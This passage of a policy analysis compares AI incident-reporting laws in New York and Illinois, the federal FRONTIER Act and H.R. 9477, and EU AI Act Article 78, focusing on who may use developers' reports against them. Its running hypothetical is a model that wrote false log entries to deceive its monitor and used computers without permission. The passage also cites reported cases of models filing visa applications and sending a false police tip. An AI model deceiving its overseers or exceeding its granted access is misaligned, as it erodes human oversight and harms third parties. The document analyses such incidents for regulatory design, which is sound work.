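Tamarack may eventually have to submit more than its one-paragraph report. The office may consider requiring further information after an incident, and it may ask developers to send it their safety frameworks. A rule requiring further information could conceivably cover the forty-page internal investigation. The office could also use its general rulemaking power to add protections, such as requiring a written reason for each transfer. But it probably couldn't stop the attorney general from using a report once she had it, because a rule about one office's procedures doesn't change another official's power to sue.

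Each large developer must also give the office the names of three contacts to receive inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". An assistant attorney general who read the paragraph would know whom to call about the log reviews. The act does not require the contact to answer, so the company could refuse until she got a subpoena.

New York, like California, can designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's. A developer that does so must send New York a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original to the federal government. This closes the gap in California's law, under which the state might never see the report. But if a federal agency set up a reporting channel and promised not to use the reports for enforcement, New York's copy would go to a state office not bound by that promise, which might pass it to the attorney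 general. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the federal limit binding on the states, because an agency's voluntary guidance could not bind them.

### Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists an effective date of January 1, 2027, and votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The state's emergency management agency runs the reporting system, issues guidance and prepares the yearly report "in consultation with the Attorney General".

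Illinois involves its attorney general earlier than New York does. New York's attorney general gets a report if the receiving office sends it. In Illinois, the attorney general can influence the form's questions and the guidance on what counts as a "critical safety incident" before any company files, and will presumably see the reports as someone who helps run the system. The emergency agency therefore probably does little to keep reports from the attorney general, even though it is the same kind of office that California chose.

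The act adds an exemption to the section of the Illinois Freedom of Information Act that lists secrecy rules from other statutes. The LegiScan summary doesn't mention any limit on official use, but a one-paragraph summary could easily leave one out.

Illinois also requires yearly audits by independent third parties and has rules on reporting and publishing the results. An auditor who compared Tamarack's practice with its published framework would probably notice that the weekly log reviews had stopped. The attorney general could then learn of the violation without reading the incident report, so even a strict bar on using the report for enforcement would protect the company less than in a state without audits. Audits also weaken the usual objection to such bars, that the state would lose its evidence.

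### The FRONTIER Act's opt-in

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would report through a confidential channel to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to restrict access to the reports to staff with "a specific need to know". Unlike California's rule, this restriction clearly covers incident reports as well as internal-use summaries.

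The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the same reports. The need-to-know rule applies to the Under Secretary, and the reporting section sets no equivalent for the states. Nor does that section limit the purposes for which attorneys general may use the reports. The Under Secretary could write regulations for the "secure transmission" of reports to them, but secure delivery doesn't restrict what they do with the reports afterward.

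The bill also gives the power to sue to a state attorney general "who has opted in", so the state officials who receive the reports are exactly those who can seek penalties under it. Oddly, the U.S. Attorney General can also sue but has no express right to the incident reports, and would have to get them from the Commerce Department or elsewhere.

The bill limits overlapping lawsuits. A state attorney general must normally notify federal officials before suing, and the U.S. Attorney General may intervene. A federal suit blocks new state suits over the same violations and pauses existing ones. These rules would spare Tamarack from defending itself in thirty courts at once, but all thirty state attorneys general could still investigate it.

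State attorneys general could also use the reports under other laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the July bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable state laws in force. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. A state attorney general could therefore read a federal report and bring a consumer-protection case like California's suit against OpenAI. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill would give developers one set of reporting duties, though as many as fifty state offices could read the reports.

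### More reports, with more in them

California's suit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control, few if any of which would have met SB 53's threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is lower because it doesn't require death or injury for a loss of control or a theft of model weights. An earlier federal draft had already removed the requirement of actual harm but left out deception by a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill includes deception, so Tamarack's incident would be reportable under it.

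The Under Secretary could also add required content to the incident form by regulation. If she required every report to state the cause and list any departures from the company's framework, Tamarack would have to describe its missing log reviews in a document sent to the state attorneys general, even though no legislature had voted on that requirement.

The most sensitive documents under the bill are probably the unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions. California leaves these copies with the developer, but the FRONTIER Act would have the developer send them to the Under Secretary. The need-to-know rule doesn't literally cover them, because it applies to reports filed under a different subsection. The state opt-in doesn't cover them either, so an attorney general would have to request or subpoena them. For audit reports, one clause has the developer send the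 Under Secretary a redacted copy, but the general rule on redactions seems to require an unredacted one.

Members of the public could use the confidential channel too, and their reports would also go to the states that opted in. If the Tamarack employee who gave the warning in January used it, her account might reach dozens of offices, any of which could reveal her identity by asking the company a careless question. Trahan's summary of the bill's nine sections lists no protection against retaliation. A limit on onward sharing might matter more to the employee than to Tamarack.

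### Penalties for silence

Giving reports to attorneys general makes reporting riskier for a company that has broken its own rules. Legislators can offset this by making it even riskier not to report. New York's higher penalty for later violations helps do this. The FRONTIER Act goes further by treating each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

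Suppose Tamarack missed log reviews for ten weeks and, if it didn't report the lapse, anyone who found out would do so only after a year. The table uses the maximum penalties, counts the lapse once under the state laws, and assumes Tamarack spends enough on AI to count as a large developer under the federal bill. Its last two columns give the chance of discovery below which silence has a lower expected cost than reporting.

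| Law | Penalty for the lapse | Added penalty for silence | If a report has a 50% chance of exposing the lapse | If a report is certain to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 25% | 50% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | 12.5% | 25% |
| FRONTIER Act | $70 million | $365 million | 8% | 16% |

The New York figure of 12.5 percent, for example, is the $500,000 expected cost of reporting divided by the $4 million cost of getting caught. When attorneys general read every report, Tamarack moves from the fourth column toward the fifth. But the FRONTIER Act's figure in the fifth column, 16 percent, is below California's 25 percent in the fourth. On these assumptions, Tamarack would have more reason to report under the federal bill than it has in California, even if every report under the federal bill were certain to expose it. Courts rarely impose the maximum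 penalty, but the comparison depends on the ratio between the penalties, not their size.

A company has less reason to report when the duty to do so is unclear. Tamarack's lawyers might argue, and a court might accept, that the deception never showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would then owe nothing for staying silent, and silence would carry less expected liability whenever the lapse is less likely to be discovered than to be exposed by a report. Because attorneys general read every report, that is nearly always the case. Heavy penalties can therefore make companies report obvious incidents, but they do little to bring in reports of borderline ones, which are often the early warnings officials would most like to see. To get those reported, a legislature has to define the incident more clearly or reduce the liability that reporting can create.

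### Why send reports to someone who can sue?

New York's findings partly explain why reports reach the attorney general. The legislature noted that developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". If voluntary disclosure has failed, someone has to be able to enforce mandatory disclosure. In New York the attorney general does this, because the office that reads the reports can't penalize a company for breaking its framework. If the office kept Tamarack's paragraph to itself, the attorney general might never learn that there was a reason to act.

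A second recipient also makes it harder to suppress a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American exports, appoints the Under Secretary. An administration seeking Tamarack's participation in a large overseas deal could leave an embarrassing report unread. It would have less control over the attorney general of a state run by the other party. This is a good reason to prefer an automatic copy to New York's "shall consider", which lets the first office stop the report from going further.

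Each additional office that receives a report adds less protection against suppression, while the risk of leaks keeps rising. Suppose each office has a 30 percent chance of ignoring a serious report and, independently, a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that every office ignores the report falls from 30 percent with one office to under 3 percent with three, so a fourth would add little. The chance of a leak rises to about 3 percent with three offices and 26 percent with thirty. Real offices aren't independent, since they read the same newspapers and face some of the same political pressure. Even so, a law could get most of the protection by sending each report to a few offices, perhaps including one that the governing party doesn't control.

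The main argument against this design is that it discourages candor. A company with 72 hours to report has to write before it knows what happened. Tamarack's engineers might suspect on the second day that the model had copied its own weights, and learn on the tenth that it hadn't. New York lets the company amend its report, but by then the first version may be in the attorney general's files. A cautious lawyer would delete the suspicion, even though another developer running a similar model would want to know about it. The good-faith exception for false statements reduces the risk of a penalty for being wrong, but it doesn't help if the suspicion prompts an investigation that finds something else.

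### The bills of late 2026

Trahan issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July bill.

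Without that override, Tamarack might have to report the same incident to the federal government, California, New York and Illinois. If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the opt-in, New York's attorney general could receive two reports of the incident, one from the Commerce Department and one from the state's own office. Limiting how she may use the federal report would do little to protect Tamarack if she could still use the state one.

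Under the two newer bills, officials would use reports in ways that neither New York nor Illinois has to consider. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The officials deciding would want to know whether the company's last model had lied to its monitor, and approval would mean less if they were forbidden to look. A licensing law that barred the use of reports for enforcement would therefore need an exception for licensing decisions. A refusal could cost Tamarack far more than any fine in the table.

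The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. An evaluator at Tamarack might see the false log entries on the same day as the engineer. A clause that restricted only the use of "reports" would not cover what the evaluator had seen, so drafters would have to decide whether the limit should apply to the document itself or to the information in it. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the computers that Tamarack's model used without permission belonged to another company, that company's lawyers would want the incident report too. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, so the state laws would apply first.

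California and New York use the same definition of an incident and nearly the same form, so Tamarack's lawyers will probably write one paragraph, with the reader they fear most in mind, and send it to both. From January, New York's rules may therefore affect how candid companies are in the reports they file in California. Comparing the two states may then reveal little about this question, although CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" that are trying different approaches to AI.

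## The AI Incident Reporting Act: a proposed ban on using reports against the developer

New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act make incident reports available to officials who can sue. Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), would let the government collect even more detailed reports but forbid it to use them against the companies that file them. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, 2026. Developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce, and section 2(d) sets out what officials may do with the reports.

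The bill has made little progress. LegiScan shows that it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Moran introduced it. By late August, two California Democrats had cosponsored it, and PolicyRisk listed no votes. Even the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). H.R. 9477 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Later bills could still copy section 2(d), since neither California nor New York has a similar provision.

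### What the developer would have to disclose

A developer would have seven days to report an incident once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one had happened. It would have to report a model deceiving its operators, even without injury or the "materially increased" risk that California requires. It would also have to report attempted thefts of model weights, capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

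Tamarack's lawyers would struggle to argue that nine days of false log entries fell outside this list. They might argue instead that the model wasn't covered. The bill applies only to models that the Secretary designates, and the Secretary may not know that an unreleased model exists. The regulations would need to designate models by capability, not by name, to cover an unreleased model.

The report must include any known "safeguard failure" or other cause. Tamarack could probably leave the lapsed log reviews out of its California report, but it would have to tell the Commerce Department about them. It would also have to update its report to the department as its investigation went on.

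The Secretary could ask for more information in each report, since the clause on contents allows "such other information as the Secretary determines appropriate", although adding a new kind of reportable event would take a formal rule. The bill directs the Secretary to avoid "undue reporting burden", which protects the company's time but does little to limit what the government may hold.

### Secrecy, privilege and two bans

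Section 2(d) would exempt the reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws, so copies held by state governments would be covered too. Filing a report wouldn't waive any legal privilege. If Tamarack's forty-page investigation was privileged because lawyers had directed it, the company could send the relevant pages to the Commerce Department and still withhold them from its opponents in court.

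The first of the two bans would stop anyone from putting a report in evidence, demanding it in discovery or otherwise using it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The ban would bind private plaintiffs as well as governments. If Tamarack's model had used another company's computers without permission, that company couldn't demand the report in a lawsuit against Tamarack.

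The same protection covers material that a developer creates "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting a report. An engineer's memo that helps with the report and also explains how to repair the monitor has two purposes, so it would probably not be protected. Tamarack would therefore have a reason to let lawyers draft the report separately and keep the engineers' best analysis out of it.

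The second ban would apply only to governments, but it would cover all "information submitted" under the bill. No federal, state or local government could use that information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. The wording resembles clauses in federal cybersecurity law. Because the ban would be federal law, it would also bind state attorneys general.

The first ban in H.R. 9477 has no exception for prosecuting false statements. The federal witness immunity law does, letting prosecutors use immunized testimony to prove perjury or a false statement. If Tamarack knowingly filed a false report, the Secretary could seek a civil penalty under the bill, but a prosecutor who brought a separate false-statement charge might be unable to show the jury the statement.

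### Three exceptions

An exception would let federal agencies use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Moran said the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly". Without this exception, the ban on using a report to regulate Tamarack might stop an agency from ordering it to fix a monitor that was still failing.

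The exception is very broad, since almost any AI safety rule aims to prevent a risk to the public. An agency could order Tamarack to restore its weekly log reviews and punish it if it disobeyed. A fine for the reviews it had already missed is harder to justify. A government lawyer could say that fines prevent risks by deterring other companies, but that argument would allow almost everything the ban forbids, and a court would probably reject it.

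Companies may worry more about restrictions on their models than about fines. If a report under H.R. 9477 described an unreleased model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, the exception would seem to allow a directive like the one that barred non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos in June.

The bill uses the definition of "agency" from federal administrative law, and that definition covers only federal bodies. A state emergency office that obtained the report could still warn hospitals, because a warning isn't regulation, but it couldn't use the report to order Tamarack to repair the monitor.

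The Secretary could use a report to check compliance with the bill and to penalize violations of it. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that failed to report for a year could owe up to $730 million.

That is so large that the company would have good reason to report even without the bans. Even if reporting gave Tamarack a 50 percent chance of having to pay California's maximum penalty of $1 million, staying silent would cost less only if the chance of discovery was below about 0.07 percent. The bans would therefore matter most for what a company writes in its report, and for events that it could plausibly decide not to report.

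The Secretary could subpoena Tamarack's records, including the forty-page investigation, to check whether a report was complete. The first ban wouldn't protect the investigation, because the company wrote it for its own purposes. The second ban might, if a court treated subpoenaed documents as "information submitted" under the bill.

The bill preserves liability that "can be established" from information obtained independently of the report. Hoefer describes two incidents that show why independence can be hard to judge. An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police received the tip in July, but Anthropic didn't detect the incident until late September and notified them in early October.

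The police already had the tip in their files, but Anthropic was the one that disclosed that a model had sent it. If Anthropic had disclosed this only in a report under H.R. 9477, the tip would still have been independent evidence, but the fact that a model sent it might not have been.

The state reporting laws create a bigger problem because H.R. 9477 doesn't displace them, so Tamarack would also have to report to California. The state's attorney general would presumably have obtained that paragraph independently of the federal report and could use it. A court would be unlikely to accept an argument that the bill protects the same information wherever it appears, because any company could then immunize its state filings by sending a copy to the federal government. The federal bans would mainly protect what Tamarack told only the federal government, such as the details of its log reviews.

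### Can an investigator follow a lead?

Section 2(d) doesn't explicitly address whether officials may use a report as a lead. The Supreme Court has dealt with this question for more than a century in cases about witnesses the government compels to testify.

An 1868 law barred prosecutors from introducing such testimony as evidence against the witness or using it against him "in any manner." In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the Court read this as protecting only the testimony itself, so prosecutors could still use it to find other evidence. Because that left the witness worse off than if he had stayed silent, the law couldn't override his Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Congress responded in 1893 with *transactional immunity*, which barred any prosecution over the matters a witness testified about.

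In 1970 Congress replaced this with a narrower protection. Prosecutors could bring a case but couldn't use the testimony or anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against witnesses who had refused to testify and argued that only transactional immunity was enough. It held that a ban on both use and derivative use protects a witness as much as the privilege does, because it leaves him and the government in substantially the same position as if he had remained silent.

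H.R. 9477's first ban is worded more like the 1868 law than the 1970 one. It forbids anyone to receive a report in evidence, demand it in discovery or "otherwise" use it in a case, but does not mention information derived from the report. A court that followed *Counselman* could conclude that the ban still allows using a report to find other evidence.

The third exception, however, suggests that the bill does ban derivative use, because preserving cases built on independent information would be pointless if officials could also build them on leads from the report. A court would probably infer such a ban, but Congress could settle the matter by adding the 1970 law's phrase. Congress should also clarify "can be established", which an attorney general could read as letting her follow a lead from the report as long as she *could* have proved the case without it.

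### Who has to prove where the evidence came from

*Kastigar* put the burden of proof on the prosecution. Once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity about related matters, the prosecution has an "affirmative duty" to prove that its evidence comes from a source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony", in the Court's words, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 718 Derivative Use Immunity*. In 2000, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same duty in *United States v. Hubbell*, where the government had compelled a witness to produce documents.

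This can be very hard for prosecutors. In the Iran-Contra affair, they sealed much of their evidence against Oliver North, a former White House aide, before he testified to Congress under immunity. A federal appeals court still set aside his convictions in 1990, because witnesses at the trial might have drawn on his televised testimony.

H.R. 9477 doesn't assign the burden of proof, and the rule in *Kastigar* wouldn't automatically apply, because it rests on the Fifth Amendment privilege, which protects people in criminal matters. Corporations don't have that privilege, and the California penalty that Tamarack fears is civil.

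A court could reasonably put the burden of proof on the government, because the government would be relying on an exception and would know where its investigators got their information. But parties who want to exclude evidence often have to show why, and the bill calls its exceptions a "rule of construction", which makes them look less like defenses that the government must prove. If the burden fell on Tamarack, the company would usually lose, because the Commerce Department wouldn't have to tell Tamarack who had received the report, and Tamarack couldn't easily get an investigator's files.

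Suppose that California's attorney general subpoenas Tamarack's review schedule in May, two months after the company reports to the Commerce Department.

| How she learned of the missing reviews | Independent of the federal report? |
|---|---|
| The employee who had warned Tamarack in January told her in February | Yes, because this happened before the report |
| She read Tamarack's state report and asked a follow-up question | Probably |
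| The same employee came forward in April, after a federal official had called about the report | Doubtful |
| A newspaper published details that a congressional aide had leaked | Doubtful, since the story came from the report |
| An FBI agent told her what the report said | No |

In doubtful cases, the burden of proof would probably decide the outcome. The attorney general could protect her case by keeping dated records of every tip and assigning investigators who had never seen the federal report. Placing the burden on her would give her a strong reason not to open the report at all, so it would work somewhat like a firewall.

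### Uses that the bill would still allow

The Secretary could share reports with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and the restrictions would still apply to the shared information. This is a clear improvement on California's and New York's rules. But the restrictions concern only regulation, enforcement and legal proceedings, so an intelligence agency or a procurement officer could still use Tamarack's report for purposes unrelated to safety without clearly violating them.

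The bans also protect only the developer. A prosecutor could try to use the report against the manager who canceled the log reviews, and a plaintiff could use it against the firm that sold Tamarack its monitoring program. Managers often decide what goes into a company's report, and some would worry more about their own liability than about the company's.

The Secretary would also have to inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours of a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplemental report. They are the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, the minority leaders of both chambers and the chairs of six committees. All but the two minority leaders normally belong to the party that controls their chamber.

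The bill requires the Secretary to "inform" these members, which may not mean giving them the full text. But the clause that keeps the restrictions in force when information is shared applies to a receiving "agency", and Congress isn't one. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A committee chair angry with Tamarack could describe its report on the House floor, and the company would have no legal remedy against him.

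The bill also sets no deadline for the government to delete a report. The Commerce Department could keep Tamarack's admissions indefinitely, and a later Congress could repeal the bans while the reports were still on file.

The bill would set no penalty for an official who misused a report and would give the developer no express right to sue. A judge could still enforce the bans by excluding evidence or dismissing an enforcement action. But the bans would do little to stop a governor's aide from using a leaked report to pressure Tamarack in private.

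### Are enforcement bars a good idea?

The case for the ban starts with the difficulty of using one reporting system both to learn about safety and to hold companies accountable. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. They say that systems designed for both goals are rare because the goals often call for opposite designs, and they suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

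Wei and Heim rely partly on two works from 2005 and 2010 for this claim. The rarity of combined systems also doesn't prove that they fail. H.R. 9477 would combine the goals to some extent, by punishing developers for failing to report while protecting what they report.

The same review by Wei and Heim also cites evidence for giving reports to enforcers. A 2023 study by Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent, possibly because companies became more careful. But people tend to notice and complain when their identities are stolen, while nobody outside Tamarack had noticed anything. Reporting to enforcers probably deters carelessness less when the company controls nearly all the evidence.

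Wei and Heim also report general agreement that governments shouldn't punish companies for reporting their own near misses, since nobody was harmed. That supports protecting Tamarack's report, but not a report about a model that killed fifty people, which H.R. 9477 would protect in the same way. In that case, though, police and victims would have plenty of independent evidence.

Opponents of the ban worry that a developer could shield its misconduct by reporting it. Tamarack could describe every missed review, warning and manager involved, and then claim that any later investigation had started from its report. The bill doesn't grant transactional immunity, so the attorney general could still prove the facts. But if the attorney general had to prove that the evidence didn't come from the report, a thorough report could make many facts hard to use.

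How much this matters depends on how many more companies would report. Suppose there are 100 incidents like Tamarack's, each involving a broken safety promise, and outsiders would discover 20 percent of them without a report. Every report leads to a penalty if there is no bar on using reports, but with a bar, the attorney general can prove an independent source for only half of the cases that outsiders would have discovered.

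| Rule | Incidents reported | Broken promises penalized |
|---|---|---|
| No bar, 30 companies report | 30 | 44 |
| Bar, 90 companies report | 90 | 11 |
| Bar, 40 companies report | 40 | 16 |

In the second row, officials get 60 more warnings and lose 33 penalties, which could well be worth it if the warnings prevent a disaster. In the third, they gain only 10 warnings and lose 28 penalties. The third row is more realistic for clear-cut incidents, because H.R. 9477's heavy fines for failing to report would lead most companies to report those anyway. The second row is more plausible for borderline incidents. The table also leaves out the possibility that companies may break more promises if they expect fewer penalties.

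Congress could narrow the shield, for example by withholding protection from a developer that had known of a violation for more than a month and done nothing. Tamarack had received a warning about its monitor in January, so it might lose protection over the ignored warning but keep it for the deception, which it disclosed promptly. But this rule would create another dispute, over what counts as "known", and companies might avoid writing warnings down.

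Some proposals would avoid the conflict by sending reports to an office that doesn't regulate. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but doesn't enforce them. Reporters could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. The hub might still share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while trying to "minimize retribution" against companies that had come forward. Without a binding limit on those agencies, a cautious lawyer would assume that a report to the hub could lead to enforcement.

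House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a similar voluntary program at NIST. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Such an agency could learn more than a hub that relies on reports, but it would need to know that an incident had happened. Tamarack could choose not to tell a voluntary program about its deceptive model.

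Voluntary programs may also attract few companies, even when they promise not to punish those that report. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a confidential program for reporting close calls. Such low participation is a good reason to make reporting mandatory, as H.R. 9477 would, and to use the ban to improve what companies write in their reports.

Some advocates of mandatory reporting care more about the government's ability to act on reports than about candor. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI development as "security-critical", like civilian nuclear power, and would require reports so that the government could counter threats to national security. H.R. 9477's first exception allows for such use. The proposal would be much harder to reconcile with a bar that kept reports away from every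 agency with power over the developer.

### Federal reports outside the bill

The federal government has collected information from AI developers without a law like H.R. 9477. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. The order directed the Commerce Department to require information about training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

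Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. H.R. 9477 has no comparable penalty for leaks. But the Defense Production Act lacks the bill's ban on using reports for enforcement, so it wouldn't have stopped officials from using a developer's test results to regulate that developer. Revoking the executive order ended the reporting program without requiring the department to delete what it had collected.

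The federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary. Under an accord signed in September, six AI companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures mostly produce information held by the companies and their auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. If a binding rule required companies to file their audits with the government, it would need its own limits on how the government could use them.

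Notifying the government is one of the ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices apply when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Tamarack's incident fits that description well. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and Hoefer reports that the guidance sets up channels for sharing incident information with all three agencies.

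Even if the agencies promised not to use a report against Tamarack, a private plaintiff could demand the report in court, and a later administration might withdraw the promise.

The guidance also encourages companies to create more evidence. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analyses and after-action reports, and notes that a candid record could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. H.R. 9477's first ban wouldn't cover most of these documents, because companies also write them to fix their systems. If Tamarack followed the guidance carefully, its forty-page investigation would probably become longer, more accurate and more useful to anyone who sued it.

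## The EU AI Act: necessary data only, deletion, and a regulator that also enforces

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act limits what information officials may request from AI developers and how long they may keep it. But the office that receives a developer's reports can also fine the developer, and the act doesn't forbid the office from using the reports as evidence. H.R. 9477, by contrast, would let American officials collect a great deal from developers but restrict what they did with it afterward.

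The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch. It supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it originally presumed for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Tamarack would be well above the EU threshold. In this example, it sells an older model in Europe and uses the unreleased one in its own offices.

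### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

The Digital Omnibus amended the act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows no changes to Article 78. Under Article 113(b), Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025. The page *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date one year later, but that is when the Commission's power to fine model developers began. During that year, developers had to report serious incidents, and the Commission had to keep the reports confidential but couldn't fine anyone over them. The act has no rule against now using those reports to decide whom to investigate.

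The first paragraph of Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It lists the interests that confidentiality should protect:

- trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code
- the effective implementation of the act, including inspections and investigations
- public and national security
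- the conduct of criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Of these, only trade secrets and intellectual property clearly belong to the developer. The protection for investigations and proceedings mostly helps regulators, who may not want a suspect to learn what they know. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the article's aims, has nearly the same list and presents confidentiality as a way to build trust between EU and national authorities. The paragraph exists partly to help officials impose fines, which makes it an awkward basis for a developer trying to block one.

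Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk from AI systems and to exercise their powers under the act. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it "for the purpose for which it was obtained".

Evidence for a fine can count as "strictly necessary" because the AI Office's powers include fining developers. Courts may also defer to the AI Office about what it needs. In *Solvay v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission decides whether information is necessary, and that it can ask for more even when it already has proof of an infringement. The word "strictly" might lead a court to look harder at a request under the AI Act. But the rule covers only what authorities request, so it does little to limit what a developer must put in a report that the act itself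 requires.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and H.R. 9477 have no equivalent of the duty to delete. The duty's weakness is that the authority decides when it no longer needs the data. If the AI Office requests data to check whether Tamarack's monitor worked in March, that need will end fairly soon. If it requests data to track systemic risk from Tamarack's models, it could plausibly need the data for as long as the company exists. The article also doesn't require the authority to tell the developer when it deletes data.

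The third paragraph protects governments. When police, border or asylum authorities use certain high-risk AI systems, regulators must consult them before disclosing confidential information that could jeopardize security. When these authorities develop the systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. No such rule covers private developers, even though a description of how Tamarack's model evaded its monitor could also be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it.

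The fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. A prosecutor with a legal right to the information therefore keeps that right.

The last paragraph lets the Commission and member states share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU under arrangements that guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". Those arrangements don't have to limit how the regulators use the information, so an American agency could keep Tamarack's report secret and still rely on it to restrict who may use the company's models.

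In Article 78, the words "strictly necessary" limit what data authorities may request, not what they may disclose. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) treats them as a limit on disclosure and argues that they set too high a threshold for regulators. Some critics who think the article protects companies too much have a fairer complaint about outsiders' access, since researchers and journalists get no right to see the filings.

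### What developers report

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities "as appropriate". Article 78 covers these reports.

A serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
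- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Tamarack's nine days of false log entries probably don't qualify, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. The act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, though lawyers could argue about whether writing code for the next training run is development or ordinary business use. The AI Office probably wouldn't get a report of the deception, though California would.

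The act gives few details about the reports. Most of the details come from *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out voluntary safety and security commitments that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the reporting terms, a signatory must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause. It must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

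BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two of the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline might matter to Tamarack, whose model ran jobs on computers it had no permission to use. If those computers belonged to a hospital and the jobs slowed its systems, the company's lawyers would find it much harder to advise against reporting.

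A report with a root-cause analysis would have to explain why the monitor failed, so it would probably reveal the employee's warning and the lapsed log reviews. Before releasing a model in Europe, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. Under the Code, the AI Office normally gets the unredacted version, while the public gets at most a summary.

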